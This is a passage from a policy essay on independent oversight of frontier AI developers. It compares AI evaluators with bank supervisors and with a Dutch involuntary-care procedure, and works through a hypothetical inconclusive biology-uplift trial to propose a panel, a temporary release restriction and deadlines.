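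- A draft federal bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has a section on audits by "independent verification organizations" and another protecting whistleblowers.
- Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, examines regulatory markets, in which companies buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and supervises.

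Rosenbacke and colleagues think evaluators need more than access. They point out that a bank doesn't choose whether to pay its supervisor, and that the supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders. Anthropic's embedded evaluators can't give orders. Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay evaluators from a fund shared by all the companies and give a supervisor the power to stop a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated capability level. A contract could create this power before any law required it.

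Banking also shows that such a power may go unused. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that the Swiss regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest measure before the bank collapsed in 2023. A supervisor who can stop a release therefore needs a deadline for deciding and a duty to give reasons when it does nothing.

Auditing could also give false reassurance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than the public. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The developer's own tests have the same limits, so neither objection is a reason to leave the decision with the developer. But both suggest that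 an auditor should be free to report that the evidence is inconclusive, and that the rules should specify in advance what happens in that case.

### An inconclusive test a week before release

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 14 June. Its framework treats the biology threshold as crossed if the model at least doubles novices' scores on a set of planning tasks, and the company must show that the model is below that level. On 7 June, it receives the results of a trial with 40 people. Those who used the model scored 1.6 times as high as those who did not, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 2.8, so the model may have given no help or may have crossed the threshold.

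A larger trial would take weeks and might still be inconclusive. The uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of participants. If the estimate stayed at 1.6, a trial with 160 people would give an interval of about 1.2 to 2.1, which still includes two. The company would need about 260 people for the upper end to fall just below two.

A rule modelled on the Dutch procedure could use the idea of temporary care from the 2025 draft and leave out the prosecutor, whose role adds delay but little technical knowledge.

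| Date | Step | Dutch counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 7 June | The company's risk team, or an evaluator inside the company, reports the result to a public panel | The care manager reports that the directive's circumstances have arisen |
| Tuesday 8 June | A temporary restriction begins, and an independent evaluator starts testing the model | Temporary care, which starts only after the petition in the Dutch draft |
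| Tuesday 15 June | The evaluator reports to the panel, and the company adds its objections | The psychiatrist's statement and the medical director's comments |
| Friday 18 June | The panel rules by the end of the day, or the restriction lapses | The judge rules within three working days |

Either the risk team or the embedded evaluator can start the procedure alone, so the company can't block it the way the clinical team blocked the sister's warning. The restriction also starts earlier than temporary care would under the Dutch draft. The earlier start is easier to justify for AI because the restriction detains nobody, and a mistaken release could harm people outside the company.

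The restriction should cover only what is in doubt and use measures the framework listed in advance. The company could still release the model on 14 June if it sent biology questions to an older model. But it could not publish the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, because nobody could recall them. If the panel cleared the model on 18 June, biologists would get the full version four days late and most other users would not be affected.

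The evaluator can't repeat the trial in a week, but can test the model directly with its safeguards off, read the participants' conversations with it, and check how the company scored their answers. This gives the panel some evidence that doesn't depend on the company's interpretation.

The panel then has to decide whether the company has ruled out that the model reaches the threshold, whether the remaining risk to other people is serious, and whether the restriction would reduce it. If the evaluator finds nothing that narrows the interval, the company has not met its burden of proof. The panel might keep the biology restriction for 60 days while the company runs a larger trial. If the new interval were 1.2 to 2.1, the panel would have to decide whether to accept the small remaining chance that the model doubles novices' scores. Because that is a judgement about acceptable risk, a public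 body should make it and publish its reasons, withholding dangerous details if necessary.

The company will probably ask for another study, just as P will probably dispute his directive. In the Dutch draft, a serious request for an expert inquiry can take a case out of the fast procedure. If the AI rule copied that provision, the company could end the restriction by asking for more evidence. A better rule would let the panel order more tests while the restriction continued, up to the 60-day limit.

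A company could also avoid an inconclusive result by not running the trial. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a published rule on what a developer must complete before its next major step, which would help prevent this. If the framework required the trial before release, skipping it would delay the model longer than an unclear result would.

Competition is harder to deal with, because a rival outside the scheme might release a similar model on 15 June with no restriction. The company could probably tolerate ten days of limited biology answers, but after 60 days it might withdraw from a voluntary arrangement. A contract could require the company to finish the procedure for any model already in training before leaving, but only a law could impose the same procedure on the rival.
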